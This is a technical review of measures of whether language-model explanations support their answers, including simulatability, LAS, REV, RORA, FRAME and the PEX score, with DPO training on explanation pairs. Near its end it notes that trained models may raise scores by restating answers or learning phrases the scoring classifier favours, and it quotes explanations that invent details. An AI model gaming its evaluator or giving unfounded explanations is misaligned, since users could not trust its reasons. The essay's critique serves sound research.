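Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers. The observer, usually a second language model, predicts the answer from the question alone and then from the question and the explanation:

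gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, train the observer to predict the answers the model gave. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith have the observer predict the correct answers instead. An explanation that clearly supports a wrong answer then lowers the score, so the score depends on the model's accuracy as well as on how well the explanation supports the model's answer.

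The alternative affects this calculation because the observer has to choose one answer over the others, but accuracy depends only on the choice, not the margin. For a single explanation, the gain is 1 if the explanation changes the observer's prediction from wrong to right, −1 if from right to wrong, and 0 otherwise. The table compares this gain with the weight of evidence when there are two answers, using the observer's probabilities.

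| Probability of the answer without the explanation | Probability with it | Gain in accuracy | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.56 |
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 0 | 1.58 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 | −1.56 |

Only the weakest explanation in the table has a gain, because its small effect happens to cross the halfway point. Three explanations with much larger effects score 0, including one that counts against the answer.

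Zeros are common in real data too. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) examined 250 explanations that GPT-3 wrote for the correct answers to commonsense questions. The version by Hase and colleagues scored 56% of them at zero, and the version by Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith scored 60% at zero. Averages over many questions are more informative, because some observers will be near the halfway point and a useful explanation will move them past it.

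The observer also has to be a different model. If the model predicts its own answers, it is always right without the explanation, so no explanation can improve its accuracy. Zhao and Daumé can use the model itself because the PEX score is based on log-odds, which can still rise when the prediction is already certain to be right. They therefore don't have to assume that a second model reasons the same way as the first.

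### Explanations that give the answer away

An observer can predict the answer perfectly from an explanation that just restates it, a problem called label leakage. For example, the explanation "This review is truthful" would greatly improve accuracy on cases the observer would otherwise have gotten wrong.

Hase and colleagues adjust for leakage in three steps:

1. Ask the observer to predict the answer from the explanation alone. If the prediction is right, count the explanation as leaking.
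2. Calculate the average gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations.
3. Take the simple average of the two results, however many explanations are in each group.

The result is the leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score. Suppose 90 out of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy by 20 points, while the other 10 lower it by 10 points. The ordinary average gain is 17 points, but the LAS score is (20 − 10) / 2, or 5.

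This adjustment can change how a model's explanations compare with people's. On commonsense questions, the observer's accuracy was 92.3% with one model's explanations and 90.1% with explanations written by people. The LAS scores were −1.3 for the model and 14.7 for people, so the model's explanations had mostly helped by revealing the answer.

Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a defect in itself. By their test, about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E (commonsense questions) leak, as do about 97% of those in e-SNLI (natural language inference). At 97% leakage, the remaining 3% of explanations determine half of the LAS score. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and the score is undefined.

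The rates are high because the test for leakage can't distinguish a restated answer from a good reason. "The review gives no specific examples" doesn't mention the answer, but an observer who reads only that sentence would probably guess "deceptive". The observer's success is close to what the PEX score measures when the experimenter leaves out the review. The variable that Hase and colleagues control for therefore includes much of what support means.

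As a check, three of the researchers took the model observer's place for 600 examples. They agreed with the model about leakage in 78% of cases, but about the effect of the explanation in only 58.5%. Crowdworkers also rated explanations on a five-point scale, and their ratings were not clearly related to the LAS scores. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the observer could guess the answer from the explanation alone. People may prefer explanations that point clearly to one answer, or they may be easily satisfied by a restatement of the answer.

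### Information beyond a restatement

REV, the measure that Chen and colleagues propose, compares an explanation with an empty one. The empty explanation, *b*, combines the question and the answer in a single sentence. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", *b* is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." The score is

REV(*e*) = log P(*a* | *e*, *b*) − log P(*a* | *b*)

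The probabilities come from two language models trained to predict correct answers, one from the empty explanation alone and the other from the empty explanation followed by a human-written one. The average score over a dataset estimates conditional V-information, which is the information about the answer that a given family of models can extract from *e* when they already have *b*.

A positive REV score means the explanation adds information in favour of the answer, zero means it adds nothing to the restatement, and a negative score means it makes the answer less probable. The score has finer gradations than a gain in accuracy. For the 250 explanations from GPT-3, a positive score matched people's judgements 80% of the time on whether the explanation supported the answer.

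The formula is the ratio measure described earlier, with *b* as the background, so the alternative affects the result only because all the probabilities add up to 1. The answer's probability can therefore rise while its odds against the alternative stay the same. Suppose a model gives "truthful" 0.4, "deceptive" 0.1 and other words 0.5, and a text changes these to 0.72, 0.18 and 0.1. The gain in log-probability is log (0.72 / 0.4), or 0.59, because the model is now more likely to give one of the permitted answers. The odds are still 4 to 1, so the PEX score is 0.

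*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports a weakness in REV that may have a similar cause. Merely restating the question received a REV score of 0.436, higher than the average for any type of explanation in the paper's experiments. REV's models see the empty explanation but not the original question, which in some datasets lists the possible answers, so restating the question may raise the score by supplying that list.

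The empty explanation also limits the score, because it already contains the answer. If the first model gives the answer a probability of 0.99 from *b* alone, no explanation can score more than 0.01. Human explanations averaged only 0.08 on e-SNLI, compared with 0.79 on ECQA, a collection of explanations for commonsense questions. Chen and colleagues attribute the low scores to explanations that follow a template such as "A implies B", but a low limit would also produce low scores. An average of 0.79 is possible only if the first model typically gave the correct answer a probability of 0.45 or less (assuming natural logarithms), even though *b* contained it. Score differences between datasets may therefore reflect how well that model extracts the answer from *b*, as well as differences in the explanations.

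REV is often positive for explanations of wrong answers. Chen and colleagues scored the reasoning that two large models wrote before answering commonsense questions. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and had an average REV score of 0.92, while Google's LaMDA answered 59% correctly and averaged 0.99. The scores were distributed similarly for right and wrong answers because the reasoning supported whatever answer followed it. A measure of support should behave this way, but it is of little use for finding errors.

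### Removing the words that leak

RORA measures what an explanation contributes once a model has learned to disregard the leaked answer. Like REV, it compares log-probabilities, but its background is the question and not an empty explanation:

RORA(*e*) = log P\*(*a* | *q*, *e*) − log P(*a* | *q*)

P\* comes from a model that Jiang and colleagues train in three stages:

1. A very simple model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. The words it relies on most, averaged over the whole dataset, count as leaks. A simple model should pick up shortcuts but not reasoning.
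2. A second model rewrites the leaking words once for each possible answer, leaving the rest of the explanation as it was. "The answer is True" may become "The answer is False", for example, while the facts stay the same.
3. The final model learns to predict the correct answer from all these versions, with a penalty if its predictions work better on one version than on another. It can't do well by relying on words that change between versions.

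Hiding the leaking words leaves gaps, which models learned to exploit in pilot experiments. For instance, a gap before the main verb is often a hidden "not".

The researchers tested RORA on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several facts. One question was whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, and the human explanation was that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The table gives average scores for human explanations like this one and for three versions that leak the answer. "Simulatability" is the version of that measure based on correct answers, and the fifth column is RORA without its three stages for removing leaks.

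| Explanation | Simulatability | LAS | REV | RORA without leak removal | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.138 | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| The same facts and the answer | 0.406 | undefined | 0.145 | 0.673 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer in one sentence | 0.376 | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.505 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | 0.406 | undefined | 0.147 | 0.673 | 0.038 |

Only RORA ranks both versions with facts above both versions without them. In the fifth column, the answer alone scores 0.673, close to the maximum of log 2 (about 0.69) for a model that starts at even odds between two answers, so nothing else in the explanation could raise the score much.

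RORA also came closer to human judgements. Crowdworkers rated how much explanations by four models added to the question and answer, and their average ratings ranked the models in the same order as RORA did. For individual explanations, RORA's correlation with the ratings was still modest at 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. The results depend on the settings, since a very strong penalty in the third stage pushes all scores towards zero.

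RORA would be harder to apply to hotel reviews than to StrategyQA. In StrategyQA, the facts change from question to question, so a simple model that sees only the explanations can't learn that horses go with "true". Explanations of hotel reviews repeat a small set of reasons, so a simple model would learn that "lacks specific details" goes with "deceptive", and RORA might then treat the reason itself as a leak.

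RORA also has a deeper conflict with the direct score, because it tends to discard part of what that score counts as support. Its second stage changes a word only if the answer makes that word easy to predict. The direct score is high for the same kind of word, one that is much more probable after the prediction than after the alternative. The alternative enters RORA through the rewritten training data, not through the final formula, which is again a gain in log-probability.

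### Whether a restatement should score highest

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, take the opposite view of restatements. They set out to test simulatability measures, which they describe as measuring the consistency between an explanation and the model's answer. Nothing is more consistent with an answer than the answer itself, so they use the bare answer as a reference and propose three axioms:

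1. A good measure gives the bare answer a higher score than any other explanation.
2. Rewording the bare answer barely changes its score, whereas changing its meaning changes the score a great deal.
3. The score of the bare answer does not depend on how well the model performs the task.

They compared four kinds of observer on e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E. The table shows some of the results, in percentage points of accuracy. Each cell lists e-SNLI first and the earlier version of CoS-E second.

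| Observer | Gain from the bare answer | Change when its meaning changes | Gap between right and wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | −7.3 / −34.4 | 12.5 / 26.9 | 6.8 / 23.4 |
| Separate models trained on correct answers | −1.7 / 17.9 | 40.5 / 83.1 | 20.2 / 27.6 |
| Separate models trained on the model's answers | 9.1 / 18.6 | 5.2 / 15.1 | 33.0 / 23.2 |
| The same, without pretraining | 54.8 / 23.8 | 40.8 / 26.2 | 1.9 / 5.4 |

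A good measure has high figures in the second and third columns and low ones in the last. None of the three pretrained observers does well in all three columns. The observers trained on the model's answers, similar to those used for LAS, hardly respond on e-SNLI when the bare answer changes its meaning. Chan and colleagues blame pretraining, the general training on large amounts of text that most language models receive first. A pretrained observer can often work out the answer without the explanation, which obscures what the explanation contributes.

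Their own measure therefore uses observers that start from random settings. They rescaled the results for each axiom to run from 0 to 1 and found that their measure beat the best existing measure on each dataset by an average of 41.7% on the first axiom and 42.9% on the third. On the second axiom, observers trained on correct answers did best overall.

The researchers also tested the first axiom on people. Because people cannot be stripped of their general knowledge, the researchers disguised 50 commonsense questions by moving every letter one place along the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". Five participants had to learn the associations from examples. Their gain from the bare answer was 71.6 points, compared with 51.6 for readable questions. When this gain was averaged with a second measure, which compares the bare answer with other explanations, the improvement was 47.7%.

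Part of these gains comes from making the observer worse at the task. An explanation can only correct predictions that would otherwise be wrong, which limits the possible gain in accuracy but not the weight of evidence. A gain of 54.8 points on e-SNLI therefore means that the observer without pretraining predicted at most 45.2% of the answers from the question alone. By the same reasoning, the pretrained observer may have predicted up to 90.9%, leaving little room for improvement.

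The first axiom is reasonable for a measure that only identifies which answer an explanation is meant to justify. It is a poor standard for good explanations, because it ranks a text with no reasons above every text that gives some. Chan and colleagues accept this limitation, noting that a bare answer gives very little information about anyone's reasoning and recommending that future work go beyond consistency. Jiang and colleagues want to measure the reasons themselves, so they consider a high score for a bare answer an error.

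### How PEX scores a restatement

The direct score agrees with the first axiom. Suppose the explanation is "This review is truthful." The words "This review is" might have a probability of 0.1 after either answer. The word "truthful" might then have a probability of 0.5 after the answer "truthful", but only 0.0005 after "deceptive". The explanation's score for "truthful" is log (0.5 / 0.0005), or 6.91. In the earlier example, the reason "The review gives no specific examples" scored only 1.61 for "deceptive".

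The high score is correct in a narrow sense, because the restatement makes it almost certain which answer the writer was defending, but the restatement gives no information about the review.

The odds-based score depends on whether the model treats the restatement as evidence. If "Analysis: This review is truthful" raises the probability of "truthful" from 0.8 to 0.99, the score is log (99 / 4), or 3.21, well above Zhao and Daumé's threshold for a consistent explanation. If unsupported assertions did not change the model's odds, the score would be near 0.

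A third outcome is possible with fine-tuned models, which may change their answer when it is restated to them. Chan and colleagues added a model's own answer to its input and asked it to answer again (first row of the table of observers). Its answer changed in 7.3% of the e-SNLI examples and 34.4% of the CoS-E examples. The added text always agreed with the model's first answer, so the most likely cause is that fine-tuning had not prepared the model for input in this form. Zhao and Daumé's classifiers also learned to answer without an analysis in the prompt, so a restatement might change their answers for the same reason.

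Splitting the score by sentence does not fully remove the effect of restating the answer. If an explanation begins "This review is truthful" and then mentions the shabby furniture, the restatement gets most of the score because it comes first. The furniture detail is scored only for what it adds to that. Deleting the restatement before calculating the score is safer.

When an explanation restates its answer within the reasons, an experimenter could borrow RORA's idea of rewriting the restatement. The experimenter would score the explanation twice as support for the same prediction, once as written and once with "truthful" changed to "deceptive", and average the two scores. If the restatement contributes 3 and the reasons contribute 1, the original scores 3 + 1 = 4, the altered version scores −3 + 1 = −2, and the average is 1, the contribution of the reasons. The method assumes that the two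 restatements have equal and opposite effects and that neither changes the effect of the reasons. It would also miss paraphrases such as "A real guest wrote this".

The table compares the measures by what they require, what they produce and how they treat the alternative and a bare restatement.

| Measure | What goes in | What comes out | Role of the alternative | Bare restatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
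| Entailment | The explanation and one answer | A verdict | None, unless the judge also assesses the alternative | Passes |
| Simulatability | An observer's predictions with and without the explanation | Gain in accuracy | The observer can choose it, but the margin is lost | Scores high if the observer would otherwise be wrong |
| LAS | The same, with predictions from the explanation alone | Average gain over leaking and non-leaking explanations | As for simulatability | Undefined if every explanation leaks |
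| Simulatability without pretraining | Predictions by observers trained from random settings | Gain in accuracy | As for simulatability | Should score highest |
| REV | The explanation, an empty explanation and two trained models | Gain in log-probability | Indirect, because probabilities add up to 1 | Should score near zero, but did not on StrategyQA |
| RORA | The question and a dataset of explanations for training | Gain in log-probability | Used in training but not in the formula | Scores near zero |
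| PEX, direct score | Probability of the explanation after each answer | Weight of evidence | Compared directly with the prediction | Scores very high |
| PEX, odds-based score | Log-odds of the answer with and without the explanation | Weight of evidence | Compared directly with the prediction | Usually scores high, depending on how the model responds |

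## How often explanations support the answer, and what training changes

Zhao and Daumé used the odds-based score to measure how often three language models' explanations supported their answers. Most explanations scored below zero. They then trained the models to write higher-scoring explanations, which raised the average score for every model on both sets of reviews.

### The reviews and the models

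They chose opinion spam detection because it requires little outside knowledge but still gives a model something meaningful to explain. They randomly split each set of reviews into three parts.

| | TripAdvisor hotel reviews | Amazon product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful and deceptive | 800 and 800 | 1,000 and 1,000 |
| For training | 960 | 1,200 |
| For validation | 320 | 400 |
| For testing | 320 | 400 |

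The Amazon reviews are a random selection from a larger collection, limited to reviews of at least 120 words so that the models had enough to explain.

The models are Llama-2-13B-chat (2023, 13 billion parameters), Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 (2024, 7 billion) and Yi-1.5-9B-chat (2024, 9 billion). Anyone can download them and read their word probabilities, but they are small and old compared with the leading models of 2026. Fine-tuning raised their F1 scores to 93% or more.

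The fine-tuning examples contained answers but no explanations, so the models learned to identify deceptive reviews without learning to explain why they are deceptive. Llama-2 and Mistral had done little better than chance before fine-tuning, so the general knowledge they drew on for their explanations probably included few reliable signs of a fake review. Explanations may support the answer more often on tasks that a model can do without fine-tuning.

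### The share of explanations below zero

Each fine-tuned model explained its answers to the validation reviews and also supplied the probabilities used to score those explanations. Zhao and Daumé report that 85.6% of Mistral's explanations, 75.4% of Llama-2's and 61.7% of Yi-1.5's scored below zero. These shares appear to combine the two sets of reviews, which total 720. Even with only one explanation per review, each share would have a standard error of less than two percentage points, so the differences between the models are unlikely to be due to chance.

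The meaning of the shares is less clear. Zhao and Daumé define an inconsistent explanation as one that fails to show why the model chose its answer over the alternative. Their example is GPT-4's appeal to positive language, which fits both answers and so should score close to zero. But they count an explanation as inconsistent if it scores below zero, meaning that it favours the alternative. An explanation that scores −0.1 therefore counts as inconsistent and one that scores 0.1 does not, although both barely change the odds.

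To count the explanations that fit either answer, an experimenter would need to set a band around zero. In natural logarithms, a band from −1.1 to 1.1 would cover explanations that change the odds by less than a factor of three, a change that Alvarez-Melis and colleagues call "not worth mentioning" in their guide. Zhao and Daumé give no figure for such a band. The shares they report instead measure how often the model moved away from its own answer after reading its own explanation.

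### Scores too low for a coherent model

The size of the negative scores casts doubt on the shares. Mistral's explanations averaged −5.6 on the hotel reviews and −6.5 on the product reviews. In natural logarithms, a score of −5.6 means the explanation cut the odds of the model's answer by a factor of about 270. The average was also negative for Llama-2 on both sets and for Yi-1.5 on the product reviews. A coherent model's explanations of its own answers cannot average below zero.

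Mistral wrote 80 explanations for each hotel review, and even the highest score per review averaged −2.1. A coherent model could give a score that low to at most about 12% of its own samples.

This limit doesn't necessarily apply to the 40 samples drawn at a temperature of 1.2, but the other 40 came from the model's unaltered probabilities. The best of all 80 explanations scores at least as high as the best of those 40, and the highest scores averaged −2.1, so for some reviews all 40 must have scored −2.1 or less. If each explanation had at most a 12% chance of scoring that low, the chance that all 40 would is less than 1 in 10³⁶.

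The result therefore reflects an inconsistency between the probabilities Mistral uses when it writes an explanation and those it uses when it reads one, not bad luck in sampling. Much of this inconsistency could come from the effect described earlier, in which any inserted text makes an almost certain model less certain.

If this effect lowered every score equally, it would have to lower them by at least 5.6 points on the hotel reviews and 6.5 on the product reviews for Mistral's corrected averages to reach zero. With a correction that large, an explanation that scored −3 would count as supporting the answer. The real effect probably varies from review to review, so adding a constant to every score wouldn't correct the shares. The true share of explanations that favour the alternative is probably lower than the published one, but the experiment doesn't show how much lower.

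A bias towards one answer could also distort the scores. Zhao and Daumé mention that many explanations for the answer "deceptive" scored low on the Amazon reviews. The models may have favoured "truthful" whenever the prompt contained an analysis, whatever it said. But this would raise the scores of explanations for "truthful" by as much as it lowered the others. Since the two answers are about equally common, it would spread the scores out without making the average negative.

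### Why another study found support almost every time

In SMARTER, a study of hateful posts by Nghiem and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini judged at least 96.4% of the explanations to be consistent with their labels. By contrast, between 14% and 38% of the explanations scored zero or more in the PEX experiment, which differs from SMARTER in almost every respect.

| | SMARTER | PEX experiment |
|---|---|---|
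| Task | Classifying social media posts | Detecting fake reviews |
| Definitions of the answers in the prompt | Yes | No |
| Order of writing | Explanation, then answer | Answer, then explanation |
| Explanations in the training data | Yes | No |
| Judge | GPT-4o-mini | The model that wrote the explanation |
| What the judge reads | Explanation and answer | Review and explanation |
| What a good result means | The explanation is consistent with the answer | The explanation raises the odds of the answer |

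Some of these differences would make the explanations better. The model can use a definition of hate speech to work out what counts as a good reason, and it can point to the offensive words in the post. GPT-4o-mini also checked the explanations that had passed the first test against the definition of their label, and 96.0% to 99.0% passed again. Fake reviews have no such definition, because a careful forger can imitate any sign of a real review.

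The order of writing also matters. A model that explains first can choose a label to suit its explanation, whereas the review classifiers had to justify an answer they had already given. Nghiem and colleagues reversed the order by giving both of their models the correct label for 384 posts and asking for explanations, but they excluded 42 posts because the labels in the output did not agree.

Other differences affect only the measurement. One of Mistral's explanations of why a hotel review was truthful cited the reviewer's recommendation of another hotel as "a practical and often truthful element in a hotel review". A judge who saw only this explanation and the label "truthful" would probably accept it, but its PEX score was −2.7. An entailment judge doesn't test whether the same reason might also suit "deceptive", and its verdict doesn't depend on a prior probability that an unfamiliar prompt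 could distort.

Human judgements of a third set of explanations fall in between. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, examined 100 explanations that GPT-3 wrote for StrategyQA questions and found that 37% did not justify the answer and 42% added no information beyond the question. Since human judges also found poor support, it is not just a product of the PEX score. How common it is depends heavily on the task and the test, and separating their contributions to the gap would require running both tests on the same explanations.

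### Training on pairs of explanations

The PEX score can also serve as a training signal. Zhao and Daumé built their training data as follows:

1. Take a review from the training set and the fine-tuned model's answer to it.
2. Have the model write 40 explanations of the answer at a temperature of 1.0 and 40 more at 1.2, for greater variety.
3. Calculate the odds-based score of each explanation and rank all 80.
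4. For hotel reviews, take the top 10% as preferred explanations and the bottom 10% as dispreferred ones. For product reviews, use the top and bottom 5%.
5. Draw eight pairs at random, each with one preferred and one dispreferred explanation.
6. For hotel reviews, discard pairs in which both scores are above zero or both are below it.

The last step removed many of the hotel review pairs. Eight pairs for each of 960 reviews would make 7,680, but only 2,796 remained for Mistral, 3,565 for Llama-2 and 4,083 for Yi-1.5. For the product reviews, the researchers kept all 9,600 pairs because so many explanations of "deceptive" had low scores. Some preferred explanations of product reviews must therefore have had negative scores, and the model learned only that they were better than the worst explanations.

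The models then learned from the pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed this method as a simpler, single-stage way to train a language model on people's preferences. The usual approach first trains a separate reward model to predict which of two texts people prefer, then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model write texts with high rewards.

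It starts from the assumption that the model should earn a high reward without moving too far from its original version. Let *r*(*e*) be the reward for an explanation, M the original model, M′ the model in training, and β a number that sets the penalty for moving away from M. The best possible M′ then gives each explanation the probability

M′(*e* | *q*, *a*) = M(*e* | *q*, *a*) × exp(*r*(*e*) / β) / Z

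where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this gives the reward in terms of the two models:

*r*(*e*) = β log [M′(*e* | *q*, *a*) / M(*e* | *q*, *a*)] + β log Z

Z is hard to calculate because it involves every text the model could write. But the method also assumes that the log-odds of preferring one explanation to another equal the difference between their rewards, and Z has the same value for both, so it cancels. If *e*⁺ is the preferred explanation and *e*⁻ the dispreferred one, training minimises

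loss = −average of log σ( β log [M′(*e*⁺ | *q*, *a*) / M(*e*⁺ | *q*, *a*)] − β log [M′(*e*⁻ | *q*, *a*) / M(*e*⁻ | *q*, *a*)] )

where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)) turns log-odds into a probability. In short, training raises the probability of the preferred explanation and lowers that of the other, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model still has in the wrong order.

With β at 0.1, the value that Zhao and Daumé used, the changes in probability have to be large before the loss becomes small. At the start, M′ and M are the same, so both logarithms are 0 and σ is 0.5. For σ to reach 0.9, the preferred explanation has to become about 3.5 billion times as probable relative to the other. If both explanations have 100 words and the change is spread evenly, each word of the preferred one only has to become about 12% more probable, and each word of the other about 10% less.

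Zhao and Daumé print this objective with the two terms swapped and without the minus sign. Minimising their version would still favour the preferred explanation, but it would give the most weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly. They trained with TRL, a widely used software library, so this is probably a misprint.

DPO uses only the order of the two explanations, so it suits scores whose absolute level is uncertain. If the prompt lowers every score for a review by the same amount, the ranking does not change, although the rule for discarding hotel pairs would still remove too many. Choosing pairs from the two ends of the ranking also helps, because rewording the prompt is less likely to reverse the order of explanations with very different scores.

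Nghiem and colleagues also used DPO, but they paired an explanation of the correct label with an explanation of a wrong label. Both explanations in a pair could support their own labels equally well, so the training mainly taught the models which label was right.

### Gains in points and in percentages

The trained models explained the answers to the validation reviews, and the original fine-tuned models scored the explanations. The table shows the average scores before and after DPO. The last column shows the gain divided by the absolute value of the starting score.

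| Model | Reviews | Before | After | Gain in points | Gain in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | TripAdvisor | −5.6 | −0.5 | 5.1 | 91.1 |
| Mistral | Amazon | −6.5 | −3.7 | 2.8 | 43.1 |
| Llama-2 | TripAdvisor | −3.9 | 2.7 | 6.6 | 169.2 |
| Llama-2 | Amazon | −4.4 | −1.8 | 2.6 | 59.1 |
| Yi-1.5 | TripAdvisor | 1.3 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 292.3 |
| Yi-1.5 | Amazon | −1.7 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 105.9 |

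All six gains are statistically significant. The paper's abstract describes them as improvements "ranging from 43.1% to 292.3%", the lowest and highest figures in the last column.

Percentage improvements are hard to interpret for a score that can be negative. Yi-1.5 had the largest percentage improvement on the hotel reviews because its average started close to zero, although Mistral and Llama-2 both gained more points there. If Yi-1.5 had started at 0.1, the same gain of 3.8 points would be 3,800%, and if it had started at exactly 0, the percentage would be undefined. Mistral's explanations of product reviews still averaged −3.7 after improving by 43.1%, a percentage that might lead a reader to think they had become fairly good.

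The gains in points are easier to interpret than the shares below zero. They are also more trustworthy, because a distortion that lowers the scores equally before and after training does not change the gain. In natural logarithms, a gain of 1.8 points means that the average explanation multiplies the odds of the answer by about six times as much as it did before training.

All three models gained less on the product reviews. One reason may be that the preferred and dispreferred explanations contrasted less. Another may be that the models went through the product pairs only once during training, compared with five times for the hotel pairs.

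Zhao and Daumé attribute Mistral's negative average on the hotel reviews after training to the quality of the samples, whose best scores averaged −2.1. They describe this as an upper bound, but the trained model averaged −0.5, which is higher. The best samples do not set a strict limit, because DPO can make a model combine good features more often than any of its training examples did. The two averages also come from different reviews, the −2.1 from training reviews and the −0.5 from validation reviews.

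### What the higher-scoring explanations look like

The paper compares explanations written before and after training for two reviews. In the first, a guest complains of a cramped hotel room with a view of other people's windows and says any Holiday Inn Express would be better. Mistral classified the review as truthful. Before training, its explanation cited the recommendation of another hotel and the details about the room, and scored −2.7. After training, it cited the specific details and the guest's evident annoyance, and scored 2.0.

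Zhao and Daumé attribute the first score to the recommendation of another hotel, which often appears in explanations of "deceptive". The model may have copied this reason from its prompt, where the worked example justifies "truthful" by noting that the reviewer suggests Trump Tower instead. Mistral repeated most of that sentence word for word. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect copied reasons that the model's classifier does not treat as support for the answer.

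The better score did not come with better accuracy. For example, the trained model quotes the guest as writing about a "gift" of windows, but the guest wrote "view".

The second review praises a phone case that broke after about nine months. Llama-2 classified the review as deceptive. Before training, its explanation was that the case had really broken within days, which has no basis in the review. That explanation scored −6.0. After training, its explanation was that the reviewer had owned the case for less time than claimed and was playing down the damage. This scored −0.6, which still counts as inconsistent.

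The first explanation in the phone case also included the claim that the review piles up praise without substance. The explanation is weak, but its score of −6.0, in natural logarithms, means that it raised the odds of "truthful" over "deceptive" by a factor of about 400. It would hardly shift a human reader's judgment that much, which again suggests that the scores are too low overall.

In both examples, the explanation written after training starts by restating the answer. Mistral's begins "The review is truthful for the following reasons", and Llama-2's introduces three reasons why the review is deceptive. The explanations written before training start with the first reason. Restating the answer can raise the odds-based score without giving any reason, so DPO may have taught the models to restate their answers as well as to choose better reasons. Two examples are too few to show how common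 this is. Zhao and Daumé do not report removing such sentences before scoring, which would have separated the two effects.

Scoring the new explanations with a different model would be another useful check. The same classifier ranked the training pairs and scored the results, so the trained model could raise its score by learning which phrases that classifier responds to.

### Comparing the answers during writing

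Two years earlier, Wang and colleagues used almost the same ratio as the direct score, but applied it while the model was writing. They wanted a large teacher model to write explanations that a small student model could learn from. They gave the teacher, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, the correct answer to each question.

A model normally picks the most probable next word, which may be a word it would write whatever the answer. Their method, a form of contrastive decoding, adds a bonus for words that depend on the answer. The bonus for a word *t* is

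G(*t*) = log [ P(*t* | *q*, *a*, earlier words) / P(*t* | *q*, *a*′, earlier words) ]

where *a* is the correct answer and *a*′ is either a wrong answer or nothing at all. The model picks the word with the highest total of log P(*t* | *q*, *a*, earlier words) and G(*t*). When there are two answers and *a*′ is the wrong one, the bonuses for all the words in an explanation add up to its direct score for *a*.

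Suppose an explanation of the answer "deceptive" could begin with "Uses" or "Lacks". "Uses" has a probability of 0.4 after either answer, while "Lacks" has a probability of 0.2 after "deceptive" and 0.05 after "truthful". Ordinary decoding picks "Uses". With the bonus added to each word's log probability, the model picks "Lacks", which scores −1.61 + 1.39 = −0.22, compared with −0.92 + 0 = −0.92 for "Uses".

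One StrategyQA question asks whether Sam Harris worships Shiva, and the correct answer is no. With ordinary decoding, the teacher wrote that Harris is a Hindu and Shiva is a Hindu god, which favours the wrong answer. With contrastive decoding, it wrote that Harris is an atheist.

Three people rated 100 StrategyQA explanations written with different methods. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

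| Method | Grammatical | Adds new information | Supports the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Contrast with no answer | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Contrast with a wrong answer | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Contrast with a wrong answer did best, which makes sense because it is the only method that compares the two answers directly. The raters agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), so the exact figures are uncertain. Wang and colleagues also found that these explanations helped an observer predict the correct answer more than human-written ones did, on all four datasets they tried. This is weaker evidence of support, because the formula they give doesn't adjust for label leakage and the bonus rewards any word that gives the answer away.

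The students, versions of T5 with three billion parameters, were then trained to write an explanation before answering. In half of the training, the teacher explained a wrong answer and the student had to give that answer after reading the explanation, so it could no longer succeed by ignoring the explanation and guessing from the question. DPO does the reverse in the PEX experiment, changing the explanations and leaving the classifier unchanged.

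The researchers randomly replaced half of the words in each student's explanation. On one set of commonsense questions, this lowered the accuracy of a student trained on human-written explanations by only 1.1 points, so its answers hardly depended on what it had written. Students trained on contrastive explanations were more sensitive to the replacements, and those that also learned from wrong answers were more sensitive still. With intact explanations, these students were about as accurate as the others. A model that ignores explanations would give every explanation an odds-based score of zero, so this kind of training might make the score more informative, but it could also make a model follow bad explanations.

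### Later work

A literature search found no replication of the PEX experiment on newer models or other tasks. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) cites the experiment but examines a related question, whether explanations mention the words that support a prediction or those that contradict it.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) is a closer parallel to the training step. It also applied DPO to the best and worst of a model's five explanations for each question. It ranked them by attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input influenced an output. An explanation ranked highly if the parts that influenced it also influenced the answer. DPO improved this agreement without making the answers less accurate, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did not achieve comparable gains.

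This is evidence for using DPO to improve explanations, but an explanation can agree with the attribution without supporting the answer over the alternative. If the positive words in a hotel review led a model to answer "truthful", an explanation that cites positive language could rank highly, even though it would fit "deceptive" equally well.

Replicating the PEX experiment would take little work or compute. Zhao and Daumé have published their code, and fine-tuning and DPO each took about 24 hours on a single graphics card. The most useful additions would be neutral text as a control, a task that models can do without fine-tuning, and questions with more than two possible answers.

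## Whether a faithful explanation must support the answer

Training raised the PEX scores, which measure how strongly an explanation supports the answer. People who ask a model for an explanation usually also want it to be faithful, meaning that it reports what produced the answer. Zhao and Daumé hold that an inconsistent explanation, one that does not support the answer, cannot be faithful. This would make most of the explanations in their experiment unfaithful.

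### The argument and its premises

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A faithful explanation must tell against the alternative.
2. An inconsistent explanation does not tell against the alternative.
3. An inconsistent explanation is therefore unfaithful.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Zhao and Daumé require an explanation to count against the alternative, and they base this requirement on Miller's work on contrastive explanation. But that work is about what people look for in an explanation, and an explanation that doesn't answer someone's question may still be true.

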